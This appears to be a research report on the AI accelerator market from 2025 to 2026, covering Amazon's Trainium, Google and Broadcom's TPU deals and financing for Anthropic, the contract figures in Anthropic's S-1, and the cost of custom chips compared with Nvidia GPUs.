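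Amazon's disclosure leaves unclear whether "landed" means delivered or running. Epoch estimates that the two Rainier sites had about 750,000 chips by mid-2025, but its delivery timeline gives Amazon only about that many Trainium2 chips in total by then. That would have left none for other customers or Amazon's own services, so the buildings probably filled up later than their roofs suggest, or deliveries came earlier than Epoch's timeline shows. Estimates of Amazon's older AI chips are even less certain, ranging from 200,000 to a million for 2024. When the owner publishes no total, outside estimates of how many custom chips exist can easily be wrong by a factor of two, which affects any calculation of Nvidia's market share.

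### A chip business with one main customer

Amazon's total also allows an estimate of Anthropic's share of the Trainium2 supply. If the two Rainier sites had 1.03 million of the 1.4 million chips, they held 74% of the supply. If those sites held 85% of the chips Anthropic used, the top of Epoch's range, Anthropic's share was about 87%. These percentages depend on uncertain site estimates, but other evidence also suggests that Anthropic used most of the supply. According to Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic was the only large outside user of Trainium2 and needed materially more chips than Amazon did for its own services. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in autumn 2025 that a small number of large customers used most of the capacity, according to The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators*.

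Having one customer of this size made it much easier for Amazon to build up its chip business. Anthropic's engineers could adapt their software to Trainium once and then run it on a million chips, whereas a thousand smaller customers would each have had to do that work. Anthropic also reportedly gave Amazon technical advice. Rainier is therefore poor evidence that ordinary companies could leave Nvidia, and in early 2026 Amazon's chip business depended heavily on Anthropic's continued growth.

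Anthropic's choice was not a pure market test either, because Amazon was financing a company that paid to use its chips. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic since the start of 2024. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) recorded pre-tax gains of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic investments, more than three times its whole chip business's quarterly revenue. Still, Anthropic had good reason to care about the chips' quality, because it was serving its main product on them. It also used Google's TPUs, so it could compare the two.

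Amazon itself used Trainium mainly for Bedrock, a service that sells businesses access to AI models from many developers. In February 2026 Amazon said that Trainium2 ran the majority of Bedrock's inference. Like Microsoft's Foundry customers, Bedrock's customers choose a model and need not know which chip runs it. Bedrock offers Anthropic's Claude, so some of its demand for Trainium also came from customers using Claude.

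### Trainium3

Amazon made Trainium3 generally available in December 2025, and Jassy wrote that it began shipping at the start of 2026. Its peak FP8 speed is about twice that of Trainium2. AWS had said a year earlier that an UltraServer with Trainium3 would have four times the performance of the existing one. Jassy claimed a much smaller gain of 30% to 40% in performance for the price (Amazon, 2026). If both figures are true and refer to the same work, the new UltraServer costs about three times as much as the old one.

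Trainium3 can't have contributed much computing in early 2026. Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would produce about 180,000 of the chips in 2025, and in February Amazon said only that Trainium3 was handling production work, without giving a number. By April, though, customers had reserved nearly all of the planned Trainium3 supply and a significant part of Trainium4, which was still about 18 months from general release.

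In December 2026, *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reported that Trainium3 delivered more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 on InferenceX, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs. This independent result is stronger evidence than anything Microsoft published for Maia 200, but buyers did not have it in early 2026.

### What Amazon's chip revenue includes

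Amazon reports its chip business's revenue as an annual run rate, which extends recent revenue over a full year. The figure was over $10 billion in February 2026, over $20 billion in April and, according to Amazon (2026), over $25 billion in July.

Each of these totals includes revenue from chips other than AI chips. The February figure combined Trainium with Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, which runs websites, databases and other ordinary software. The April figure also included Nitro, the chips that handle networking, storage and security in Amazon's data centres. Graviton is itself a large business. Amazon (2026) said that 98% of the 1,000 largest customers of its main server-rental service used it.

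The wider definition may account for much of the apparent doubling between February and April. Jassy said the chip business grew by nearly 40% in the first quarter (Amazon, 2026), which would raise a run rate of $10 billion to about $14 billion. The other $6 billion must come from adding Nitro, or from a February figure that was well "over" $10 billion.

Jassy also said that the run rate would be about $50 billion if the chip business were a separate company that sold the year's output to AWS and others. The difference arises mainly because AWS rents out most of its chips and collects the revenue over several years, whereas a chip seller records the full price at once. The $50 billion figure is fairer to compare with Nvidia's revenue, but it depends on the price Amazon assumed for chips it had never sold.

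In April Amazon said it had received more than 2.1 million AI chips over the previous 12 months, over half of them Trainium. Most of the others were presumably Nvidia GPUs, and a Blackwell GPU is several times as fast as a Trainium2, so Trainium probably provided well under half of the new computing power.

### Later commitments to Trainium

In April 2026 Amazon announced that Anthropic would secure up to five gigawatts of current and future Trainium chips. That maximum is more than two and a half times the projected IT power of the finished New Carlisle campus. OpenAI, which had mainly used Nvidia GPUs, committed to about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, starting in 2027. Uber was using Trainium3 to train some of its models. Meta also signed a large chip agreement with Amazon in the same period, but it was renting Graviton processors, so the deal adds to Amazon's chip revenue but isn't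 evidence of demand for Trainium.

According to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), customers had committed more than $225 billion to Trainium. At the April run rate, the entire chip business would need about 11 years to earn that much, so most of the money depended on data centres that Amazon had yet to build. The commitments only partly reduced Amazon's dependence on Anthropic, which could account for up to five of the seven gigawatts that it and OpenAI agreed to.

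On the October 2026 earnings call, Jassy said that AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). That is about 2.25 million a year, including Nvidia's chips, only slightly more than the 2.1 million in the year to April. Any large increase in computing power would therefore have come from faster chips.

Amazon also decided to sell Trainium to companies for use in their own data centres. Sales will begin in late 2027, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). Until then, companies can only rent Trainium from AWS, whereas they can already buy Nvidia's chips for their own data centres.

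## What did Google agree to supply to Anthropic?

In October 2025 Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to one million TPUs. Anthropic valued the deal at tens of billions of dollars and expected it to bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. In April 2026 the two companies and Broadcom, Google's main design partner for the TPU, agreed on several more gigawatts from 2027. Broadcom was already delivering TPUs to Anthropic in the summer of 2026, whereas Amazon will not sell Trainium for use outside its own data centres until late 2027. The TPU therefore competed with Nvidia's GPUs more directly than Trainium or Maia did.

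### Ironwood and its successors

The first agreement mainly covered Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU. Google can link 9,216 Ironwoods in a single pod, so a very large model can run across thousands of TPUs and still use their fast direct connections. By comparison, Microsoft links 4 Maia 200s in a tray, and Amazon links 64 Trainium2s in an UltraServer.

Google split the eighth generation of its TPU into two chips. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in September 2026 that the company had begun shipping the TPU 8i, an inference chip with more memory and bandwidth than Ironwood. He said the 8i had reached production before MediaTek's chip, the 8t. MediaTek's chip is therefore the one for training. Earlier accounts had disagreed with one another on this point.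 Tan also claimed that the 8i matched or surpassed Nvidia's Vera Rubin, but he cited no test, and Broadcom profits from every 8i it ships.

### Renting from Google or leasing through Broadcom

Anthropic gets TPUs in two ways, which press reports often fail to distinguish. It can rent them from Google Cloud, with Google owning the chips and keeping them in its own data centres. Amazon's arrangement with Anthropic in Indiana works the same way. Or Broadcom can deliver complete racks of TPUs to a data centre that isn't Google's, where Anthropic leases the racks and pays another company to house and run them.

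The October deal seems to have included both chip sales and cloud rentals from the start. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in December 2025 Broadcom CEO Hock Tan named Anthropic as the previously undisclosed client behind a $10 billion TPU order, and that Anthropic was among the first companies to use Ironwood. Broadcom also disclosed a second Anthropic order, worth $11 billion, for delivery in late 2026. SemiAnalysis estimated at the time that Broadcom would sell about 400,000 of the million chips and that Anthropic would rent the other 600,000 from Google Cloud.

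Broadcom's part has probably grown since then. According to VectorShift's transcript of its June 2026 earnings call, Broadcom said it was providing Anthropic with over one gigawatt of TPU capacity that year. If a million TPUs need "well over a gigawatt", 400,000 would need only about half a gigawatt. It is unclear how much Broadcom's capacity overlaps with the 2026 gigawatt in the October announcement, which Tom's Hardware attributes to Anthropic's agreement with Google Cloud. Either the two figures cover largely the same chips, or Anthropic expected closer to two gigawatts in 2026.

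Anthropic (2026) announced that the April agreement covers "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPUs from 2027, but gave no exact figure. The widely reported figure of 3.5 gigawatts comes from a securities filing by Broadcom, which describes it as the part of the commitment that Anthropic will access "through Broadcom". The full commitment is therefore larger, and Google Cloud presumably supplies the rest. Tom's Hardware reports that the 3.5 gigawatts are in addition to the 2026 capacity, and that Anthropic's use of them depends on its continued commercial performance.

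Five months later, Broadcom's forecast was much higher. Tan expected Anthropic to deploy 5 gigawatts of TPU 8i in 2027 and saw "clear line of sight" to 10 more in 2028, according to the transcript in StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. A supplier's forecast is weaker evidence than a signed contract, but Broadcom said it had secured enough supply to meet its revenue forecasts for both years.

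### How Anthropic leases racks it could not afford to buy

Anthropic's annual revenue was running at less than $9 billion when it announced a $50 billion programme of American data centres in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how outside investors came to pay for the first of Broadcom's TPUs.

AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal, borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors led by the asset manager Apollo to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU racks, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It must then cover most of what the senior lenders have not recovered, up to a reported $29 billion.

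Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the debt, most of which pays 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%, partly because its lenders are repaid last. The guarantee itself therefore lowers the rate by at most 2.75 percentage points. Investors still lent that $4.5 billion, relying on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of used TPUs, which had hardly any market.

Broadcom also agreed to accept IOUs for rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement of 31 March 2026 that lets Anthropic cover its quarterly payments on leased Broadcom equipment with up to $42 billion of notes. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. Rent that fully repaid $34.5 billion over five years at about 6% interest would total roughly $40 billion, so the notes could cover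 nearly all the rent on the first gigawatt, if they apply to that equipment.

### Fluidstack's sites and Google's guarantees

The racks also need buildings with a large power supply. Anthropic's partner for these buildings, Fluidstack, develops and operates AI data centres. It rents each building from a developer and supplies the finished capacity to Anthropic. Epoch AI identifies five sites whose developers have borrowed money to build for this programme.

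| Site | Developer | State | Power for computing equipment | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | New York | 378 MW | $3.2 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | Texas | 207 MW | $1.7 billion |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | Texas | 168 MW | $1.3 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | Louisiana | 245 MW | $3.25 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | Probably Indiana | 430 MW | $5.7 billion |

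Together they have room for 1.43 gigawatts of equipment, enough for the first gigawatt of TPUs with some to spare.

Google owns none of these buildings, but it helps the developers borrow by guaranteeing leases. At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack has a ten-year lease and starts paying rent as TeraWulf hands over each building. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. The guarantee takes effect only once the lease begins, so it does not protect lenders against construction delays, which may be why TeraWulf still pays 7.75% interest on its Lake Mariner debt. Converge Digest puts Google's lease guarantee for Cipher's site at $1.4 billion, about four-fifths of the debt there.

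There is stronger evidence that these sites were meant to hold TPUs than that they did. Epoch AI describes all five as the data centres that will house Anthropic's TPU systems. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* says that the leased TPUs were reportedly bound for New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana, which matches the list if Meridian Arc is in Indiana. Neither source establishes that TPUs were running at a particular site. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the first data centre under Anthropic's leasing programme began operating in 2026, but does not identify the site or its chips. Anthropic commits to buildings before chips, so it could in principle fill some of the space with other accelerators.

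### Contract sizes in Anthropic's securities filing

In October 2026 Anthropic published an S-1, the document an American company must file before selling shares to the public. It contained the first firm figures for these contracts, and Anthropic revised some of those figures in November.

| Agreement | Size | Period | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google hosting contract | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic owes the minimum even if it uses less |
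| Further TPU capacity, from Google and others | $125–150 billion (estimate) | 2028 to 2031 | Depends on delivery, prices and other conditions |
| Notes for Broadcom rent | Up to $42 billion | From March 2026 | Covers rent only; Anthropic cannot draw cash |
| SpaceXAI, for Nvidia-based capacity | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side can cancel from early 2027, on 90 days' notice |

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports a Google minimum of about $114.5 billion in the first version. The minimum later rose to $121.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Spread evenly, that comes to about $16.5 billion a year. An earlier press report had put Anthropic's commitment to Google Cloud at $200 billion over five years, or $40 billion a year. Zinner cautions that the press figure and the minimum may cover different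 agreements. The press figure could include some of the TPU capacity planned for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic leaves out of its table of obligations.

Google's accounts don't help reconcile them. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found that Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not name Anthropic in its 2026 securities filings and referred only to "a private company". Broadcom named Anthropic in its April filing but wrote "our customer" in its quarterly report.

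Google, like Amazon, was also financing its customer. According to Zinner, it bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and offered up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions including revenue targets and the terms of certain computing contracts with other companies. The size of the TPU contracts therefore partly reflects Google's willingness to fund and guarantee them, as well as Anthropic's opinion of the chip.

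Anthropic signed these contracts much faster than suppliers could deliver on them. Global Data Center Hub reports that the leases Anthropic had signed but not yet begun, for all kinds of equipment and buildings, grew from about $50 billion at the end of 2025 to $321 billion by 30 June 2026. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in total commitments was still conditional or could be cancelled. Some of it depended on whether suppliers could raise money, find buildings or get permits.

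### How much of the 2026 gigawatt had arrived?

Neither Anthropic nor Broadcom has published a running total of TPUs delivered or switched on, but their statements give a partial timeline.

| Date | Contracted or forecast | Delivered | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Up to 1 million TPUs, well over 1 GW in 2026 | Undisclosed | TPUs that Anthropic already used, number undisclosed |
| December 2025 | Broadcom orders of $10 billion and $11 billion | Undisclosed | Some Ironwoods |
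| April 2026 | Several more gigawatts from 2027, about 3.5 GW through Broadcom | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| September 2026 | Broadcom forecasts 5 GW in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028 | Ironwood "in high volume" over the previous quarter | Undisclosed |

In early 2026, the gigawatt deployment was still mostly a plan. Broadcom and its partners closed the $35 billion financing for it only in June, and the deployment was under way by September, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Broadcom expected to speed up its Ironwood shipments to Anthropic in the three months ending in early November.

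Lenders release the money as racks arrive, so the amount paid out is one way to estimate progress by the end of the year. Epoch AI expected lenders to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027. At an even pace from June 2026, they would have released about $12 billion by early December, or about a third of the $34.5 billion.

Broadcom's revenue suggests an upper limit on Anthropic's custom-chip purchases. The company forecast $58 billion of AI revenue for the financial year that ended around the start of November. If custom chips made up 73% of that, as they did in the summer quarter, they brought in about $42 billion. Tan expected Anthropic to become Broadcom's largest custom-chip customer in 2027, which implies that another company, almost certainly Google, was larger in 2026. Anthropic would then have accounted for less than half of the custom-chip revenue, or under $21 billion, which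 would cover at most about 60% of the cost of the gigawatt.

Broadcom had therefore probably delivered between a third and three-fifths of its gigawatt to Anthropic by late 2026. Both limits are rough, because lenders may pay out unevenly and the mix of Broadcom's revenue may have changed over the year. The amount running was smaller, since operators have to install, connect and test each rack after it arrives. The estimate excludes the TPUs that Anthropic rented inside Google's cloud, for which there is no comparable evidence.

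Even a full gigawatt would have been less than a third of Anthropic's new capacity. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's total capacity across all kinds of chips at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and 5 gigawatts in 2026, an increase of 3.6 gigawatts.

### Are the TPUs for inference only?

Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it trains and runs Claude on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, and matches each job to the chip that suits it. In October 2025 it had also listed testing and alignment research (work on making models behave as intended) among the uses of the new capacity. Some reports, however, say that Anthropic wanted the TPUs only to run finished models. Broadcom's description of Ironwood as optimised for inference may have encouraged that reading.

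Anthropic's spending also makes an inference-only fleet less likely. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Those figures cover every kind of chip, so they don't show how Anthropic used its TPUs, and it may well have reserved the leased Ironwoods for inference. But the general claim that Anthropic uses TPUs only for inference contradicts the company's own account.

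### The TPU as a rival product

When Anthropic rents a TPU from Google Cloud, Nvidia loses at most the GPU that Google might have installed to serve Anthropic. Google can rent out only as many TPUs as it has space and power for, and it needs many of them for its own models. Deliveries through Broadcom remove that limit. Fluidstack's buildings are outside Google's cloud and could have housed Nvidia's GPUs, and the investors who paid for the racks could have lent against GPUs instead. At these sites, the TPU works much like a merchant chip, except that Broadcom and Google use their own credit to help a customer acquire it.

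Anthropic was an unusually easy customer to win, however. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said that Anthropic's teams had used TPUs for several years, so they already had the software and experience that a new buyer would lack. Anthropic also kept buying Nvidia capacity. Its agreements with SpaceXAI, which rents out Nvidia GPUs, will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceXAI delivers all the agreed capacity. That is more than twice the yearly average of Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, although Anthropic can leave the SpaceXAI agreements far more easily. Anthropic was so short of computing power in 2026 that the TPUs it ordered probably supplemented its Nvidia chips more than they replaced them.

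Other outside buyers had not gone as far as Anthropic. In November 2025, press reports said Meta was in talks to rent TPUs from Google in 2026 and install them in its own data centres from 2027. A deal with Meta would have been stronger evidence of outside demand for TPUs than the one with Anthropic, because Meta is one of Nvidia's largest buyers and did not depend on Google for funding. But when Tan went through Broadcom's main customers in September 2026, he named only Google and Anthropic as recipients of TPUs. Meta and OpenAI were buying chips of their own design from Broadcom, with 3 gigawatts of Meta's MTIA planned through 2028 and 1.3 gigawatts of OpenAI's Jalapeño planned for 2027.

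Sales of TPUs to other companies also make it harder to estimate who owns the world's AI chips. Epoch AI has so far counted every TPU as Google's, but plans to revisit this as Broadcom begins selling them to companies such as Anthropic.

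## How much cheaper was a custom chip than an Nvidia GPU?

Per unit of peak 8-bit speed, Google's TPU v7 cost Google about a third as much in late 2025 as Nvidia's newest GPU, the B300, cost its buyers. The saving on a running system was much smaller, because chips are only part of the cost of serving a model. SemiAnalysis estimated that the full cost of a TPU v7 to an outside customer was 30% to 40% below that of Nvidia's newest systems. In 2026 tests, the saving ranged from none to nearly half, depending on how fast users needed replies and which number format the chips used.

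### From manufacturing cost to price

If a chip costs $C$ to make and the seller's gross margin is $m$, its price is

$$P = \frac{C}{1-m}$$

A seller with a 60% margin therefore charges $2.50 for each dollar of manufacturing cost, and one with a 75% margin charges $4.

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the cost of the GPU that came before the B300. The memory costs $2,900 and the advanced packaging $1,100. The processor accounts for less than 15% of the total. Most of the rest pays for the circuit board, power parts, testing and failed units. When a package fails its test, Nvidia also loses the processor and memory inside it. Epoch AI assumes that between 5% and 35% of packages fail.

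With a gross margin of 75% to 80%, a B200 would sell for $25,600 to $32,000. Reported prices are higher. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a range of $30,000 to $40,000 in March 2024, and Epoch AI uses $37,000. The $37,000 price implies a margin of 83%, but it probably covers part of the server as well as the chip. Nvidia's company-wide margin was about 75%, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia Q4 shines, sees strong hyperscaler, enterprise demand*.

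The TPU v7 costs about $5,000 to make, and Google buys it from Broadcom. If Broadcom's margin is 60%, Google pays $12,500. Epoch AI estimates a median price of $12,000 from a range of costs and margins. The margin is the weakest part of this estimate. At 50% the price would be $10,000, and at 65% it would be $14,300. The bank UBS estimated a margin of 55%. In early 2026 Broadcom's Hock Tan rejected a suggestion of 45% to 50% and said that AI chips would have much the same margin as Broadcom's other chips, which suggests 60% or more.

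SemiAnalysis estimated that a Trainium2 cost Amazon about $4,000. Amazon's design partners earn much less per chip than Broadcom does, and Trainium2 is a smaller product, with half the memory of a B200.

### Dollars per H100-equivalent

To compare these prices, we need each chip's speed relative to an H100. The B300 runs at 5 petaFLOPS in FP8, 2.53 times the speed of an H100. NVIDIA lists 720 petaFLOPS for a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 B300s, which works out to 10 petaFLOPS per GPU. NVIDIA's figure is twice as high because it applies only when half the weights are zero, which lets the chip skip half the multiplications.

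The B300's price is less certain. HSBC estimated $3 million for a GB300 rack, and Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million. After allowing for networking and other parts, Epoch AI estimates $38,000 to $49,000 per GPU, and the table uses $43,000.

| Chip | Price to its buyer | H100-equivalents per chip | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v7 | $12,000 | 2.33 | $5,200 |
| Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $6,000 |
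| B200 | $37,000 | 2.53 | $14,600 |
| B300 | $43,000 | 2.53 | $17,000 |

By this measure, the B300 costs 3.3 times as much as the TPU v7 and 2.8 times as much as Trainium2. It looks worse than the older B200, which has the same 8-bit speed at a lower price. The B300 has about 100 GB more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic, but neither affects the number of H100-equivalents.

Including 4-bit speed narrows the gap. In a separate analysis of performance per dollar, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format, and appears to use the B300's 4-bit speed. Trainium2 then offers 1.9 times the B300's performance per dollar, instead of 2.8 times. The same calculation gives about 2.2 times for TPU v7. Epoch also cautions that its prices make the custom chips look cheaper than they are, because Nvidia's price covers design work, software and profit, while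 Google and Amazon pay for their own design teams separately.

Most of the price gap comes from margins. Per H100-equivalent, a B200 costs about $2,530 to make and a TPU v7 about $2,150, only 15% less. Nvidia could cut the B200's price to about $13,000, matching the TPU v7's price for the same peak speed, and still have a gross margin of about 50%.

### From a chip to a working system

A buyer also has to pay for servers, networking, a building and electricity. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, estimated what Anthropic would pay for its million TPUs. They valued the 400,000 that Broadcom would sell in finished racks at about $10 billion, or $25,000 each. They estimated that renting the other 600,000 from Google would cost $42 billion, or $70,000 each, which covers five years at their estimated rent of $1.60 per chip-hour.

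The custom chip's rent is an estimated 41% below the hourly cost of an Nvidia GB300, which implies that the Nvidia system costs about $2.71 an hour, or $119,000 over five years.

| What the money pays for | TPU v7 | GB300, per GPU | Nvidia's cost relative to the TPU's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip | $12,000 | $43,000 | 3.6 times |
| The chip in a finished rack | $25,000 | $51,000–55,000 | 2.1 times |
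| Five years of use | $70,000 | $119,000 | 1.7 times |

The middle row is the least certain. The GB300 figure is what Apple reportedly paid, and a hyperscaler that buys far more would probably pay less. TPU racks may also have become more expensive. CRN reported $35 billion of financing for Anthropic's first gigawatt, which comes to $35,000 for each TPU in a rack if the gigawatt powers a million of them, and more if it powers fewer.

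Nvidia's systems keep some of their price disadvantage at the rack level, partly because Nvidia also earns its margin on the processors, switches and cables it supplies with its GPUs. Patel and colleagues estimated that Google's own total cost for a TPU v7 was 44% lower than that of a GB200, the rack version of the B200.

Power costs reduce Trainium2's advantage in particular. It is rated at about 740 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with 550 for the B300 and 410 for TPU v7. A data centre draws roughly twice its chips' rated power, according to Epoch AI. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose each kilowatt costs $1,500 a year, including the building and electricity, and chips last five years.

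| Yearly cost per H100-equivalent | TPU v7 | Trainium2 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | $1,000 | $1,200 | $3,400 |
| Building and electricity | $1,200 | $2,200 | $1,700 |
| Total | $2,200 | $3,400 | $5,100 |

The B300 now costs 1.5 times as much as Trainium2, instead of 2.8 times, and 2.3 times as much as TPU v7. The example leaves out servers and networking.

### Spreading the cost of a design

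Designing a chip costs roughly the same however many are made. The technology blog Live in the Future uses $500 million as an example design cost for a custom inference chip. That adds $500 to the cost of each chip if the company makes a million of them, but $10,000 if it makes 50,000. The larger amount is about twice what it costs to manufacture a TPU v7.

Google can spread such a cost over many chips. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Microsoft had made only tens of thousands of Maia 200s by August 2026, so its design costs could have cancelled much of the saving on each chip. It is unclear from Microsoft's claim of 30% better performance per dollar whether the company counted those costs. Some of the design work will carry over to later Maia chips, however, so not all of its cost should be counted against Maia 200.

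### How much of the peak speed a chip delivers

No chip runs at its peak speed all the time. The share of the peak that a model actually uses is called utilisation, and the cost of useful arithmetic is

$$\text{cost per useful operation} = \frac{\text{hourly cost}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

Patel and colleagues assumed 30% utilisation for training on a GB300 and 40% for Anthropic on TPUs. On those assumptions, Anthropic would pay 52% less for the same amount of useful computation on TPUs than on GB300s. If both chips ran at 30%, the saving would be about 36%, so almost a third of the estimated saving depends on Anthropic using its TPUs better than a typical buyer uses GPUs. With the GB300 at 30%, the two systems would cost the same if the TPU's utilisation fell to 19%.

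Utilisation is probably higher on TPUs. Nvidia calculates peak speed at a clock rate that the GPU can't sustain under a heavy load, and even in tests designed to keep the arithmetic units busy, Blackwell GPUs reached only 70% to 80% of that peak. Google used its TPUs mainly for its own work, so it had less reason to advertise an unrealistic peak. Anthropic also employs former Google engineers who know how to tune programs for the chip. A company without such engineers might get much lower utilisation, and it would also have to pay for the software work.

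A TPU can also lose much of its speed when a model's blocks of numbers are too small to fill the chip's grid. Like the first TPU, the TPU v7 has a 256-by-256 grid, and it fills any unused positions with zeros. In attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, many models work with blocks 128 numbers wide, which can use at most half of the grid. Blocks 64 numbers wide, as in OpenAI's gpt-oss, can use at most a quarter. Nvidia's GPUs work with smaller blocks and lose much less.

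### What the 2026 tests found

In September 2026 SemiAnalysis published the first inference tests of TPU v7 by anyone other than Google, in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026). The tests ran Qwen3.5 397B, a large model with downloadable weights, on TPU v7 and on Nvidia's B200 and B300. All three chips used FP8, and each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The cost estimates are for a large company that buys the TPUs.

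| Requirement | TPU v7's cost per token compared with B200 | Compared with B300 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per second for each user | 34% lower | 49% lower |
| 100 tokens per second for each user | 19% lower | 34% lower |
| Typical complete reply within 20 seconds | 8% lower | 25% lower |

The TPU did best when it served many users at a modest speed. At 20 tokens per second, it produced about 5% more tokens per chip than either GPU. The saving at that speed was large, but users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for the first token, compared with 3.8 seconds on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300. At most other settings the TPU was slower, but its lower hourly cost more than made up for this. When the requirement was a typical reply time of around 30 seconds, the B200 was cheaper.

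The main comparison left out two of Nvidia's main strengths. The first is 4-bit arithmetic (FP4), for which TPU v7 has no fast mode. Ibarra and colleagues acknowledge that Nvidia still leads when its GPUs run in FP4, at some loss of quality. The second is disaggregated serving, in which separate groups of chips handle prefill and decode. The main comparison used ordinary GPU servers without it. When they compared the TPU with a GB300 rack that used it, the rack delivered about 30% more per dollar at medium reply times, even though they used Google's own cost for the TPU, which is lower than an outside buyer's.

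Google already used disaggregated serving for its Gemini models but had not finished the version for outside customers, so the TPU results could improve. But Google's engineers had spent hundreds of hours tuning the software for the chosen model, and that software was still in private testing. A customer with a different model might not have saved as much, and the software was even less mature in early 2026.

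### Nvidia's argument about cost per token

Nvidia responds to cheaper chips by arguing that customers should compare the cost per token, since a more expensive system can produce cheaper tokens if it produces enough of them. In February 2026, Huang said Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems delivered "an order-of-magnitude lower cost per token", Constellation Research reported.

Independent tests support a tenfold reduction in cost per token from Nvidia's H100 to its GB300 NVL72. SemiAnalysis found that the best GB300 configuration produced about 17 times as many tokens per GPU as the best H100 configuration in FP8. The GB300's total cost per GPU was only about 70% higher, so each token cost about a tenth as much. When the GB300 ran in FP4, which the H100 doesn't support, it produced 32 times as many tokens per GPU as the H100, and each token cost about a nineteenth as much.

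A B300 has only 2.5 times the peak 8-bit speed of an H100, so most of this gain must come from more memory, faster connections and better software. In one test, software changes alone raised a B300's output from about 1,000 to 14,000 tokens per second. These changes included disaggregated serving, spreading the model across many GPUs, and predicting several tokens ahead. The price per H100-equivalent therefore understates how much better Nvidia's newest systems are at inference. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that also counts memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

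But a large improvement over the H100 doesn't mean Nvidia's systems are cheaper than custom chips, which have improved too. Nvidia's claim of up to 50 times the output of H100-generation systems has the same weakness. It is also a projection, and it compares a GB300 running in FP4 with an H100 running in FP8. According to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Tops New AI Inference Benchmark*, Nvidia also said that a $5 million GB200 system could generate $75 million in revenue from tokens. If that is right, a company short of electricity or space should care more about a system's output than its price, though a custom chip with the same output and a lower price would still be the better purchase.

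Nvidia's ordinary servers can be cheaper per token than its newest rack. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* compared several systems in July 2026 running DeepSeek V4 Pro in FP4 at a very high reply speed. A million tokens cost $1.41 on ordinary B300 servers, $2.10 on a GB300 rack and $5.92 on a GB200 rack. The direct comparisons with TPU v7 support Nvidia's argument only for some uses, chiefly those that suit FP4 or a large GB300 rack. The later evidence on Trainium went against Nvidia, since Xie and colleagues found in December that Trainium3 delivered more per dollar than the GB300.

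### How much of the saving reached customers

To win customers who could use Nvidia's GPUs, Google needs to make the same work cheaper for them on its TPUs, but it can keep the rest of what the TPUs save as profit. Anthropic's estimated rent was 30% below the cost of a GB200 and Google's own cost was 44% below it, so the rent was about 25% above Google's cost. Patel and colleagues estimated that this gave Google a better profit margin than most cloud companies earned on large rentals of Nvidia GPUs.

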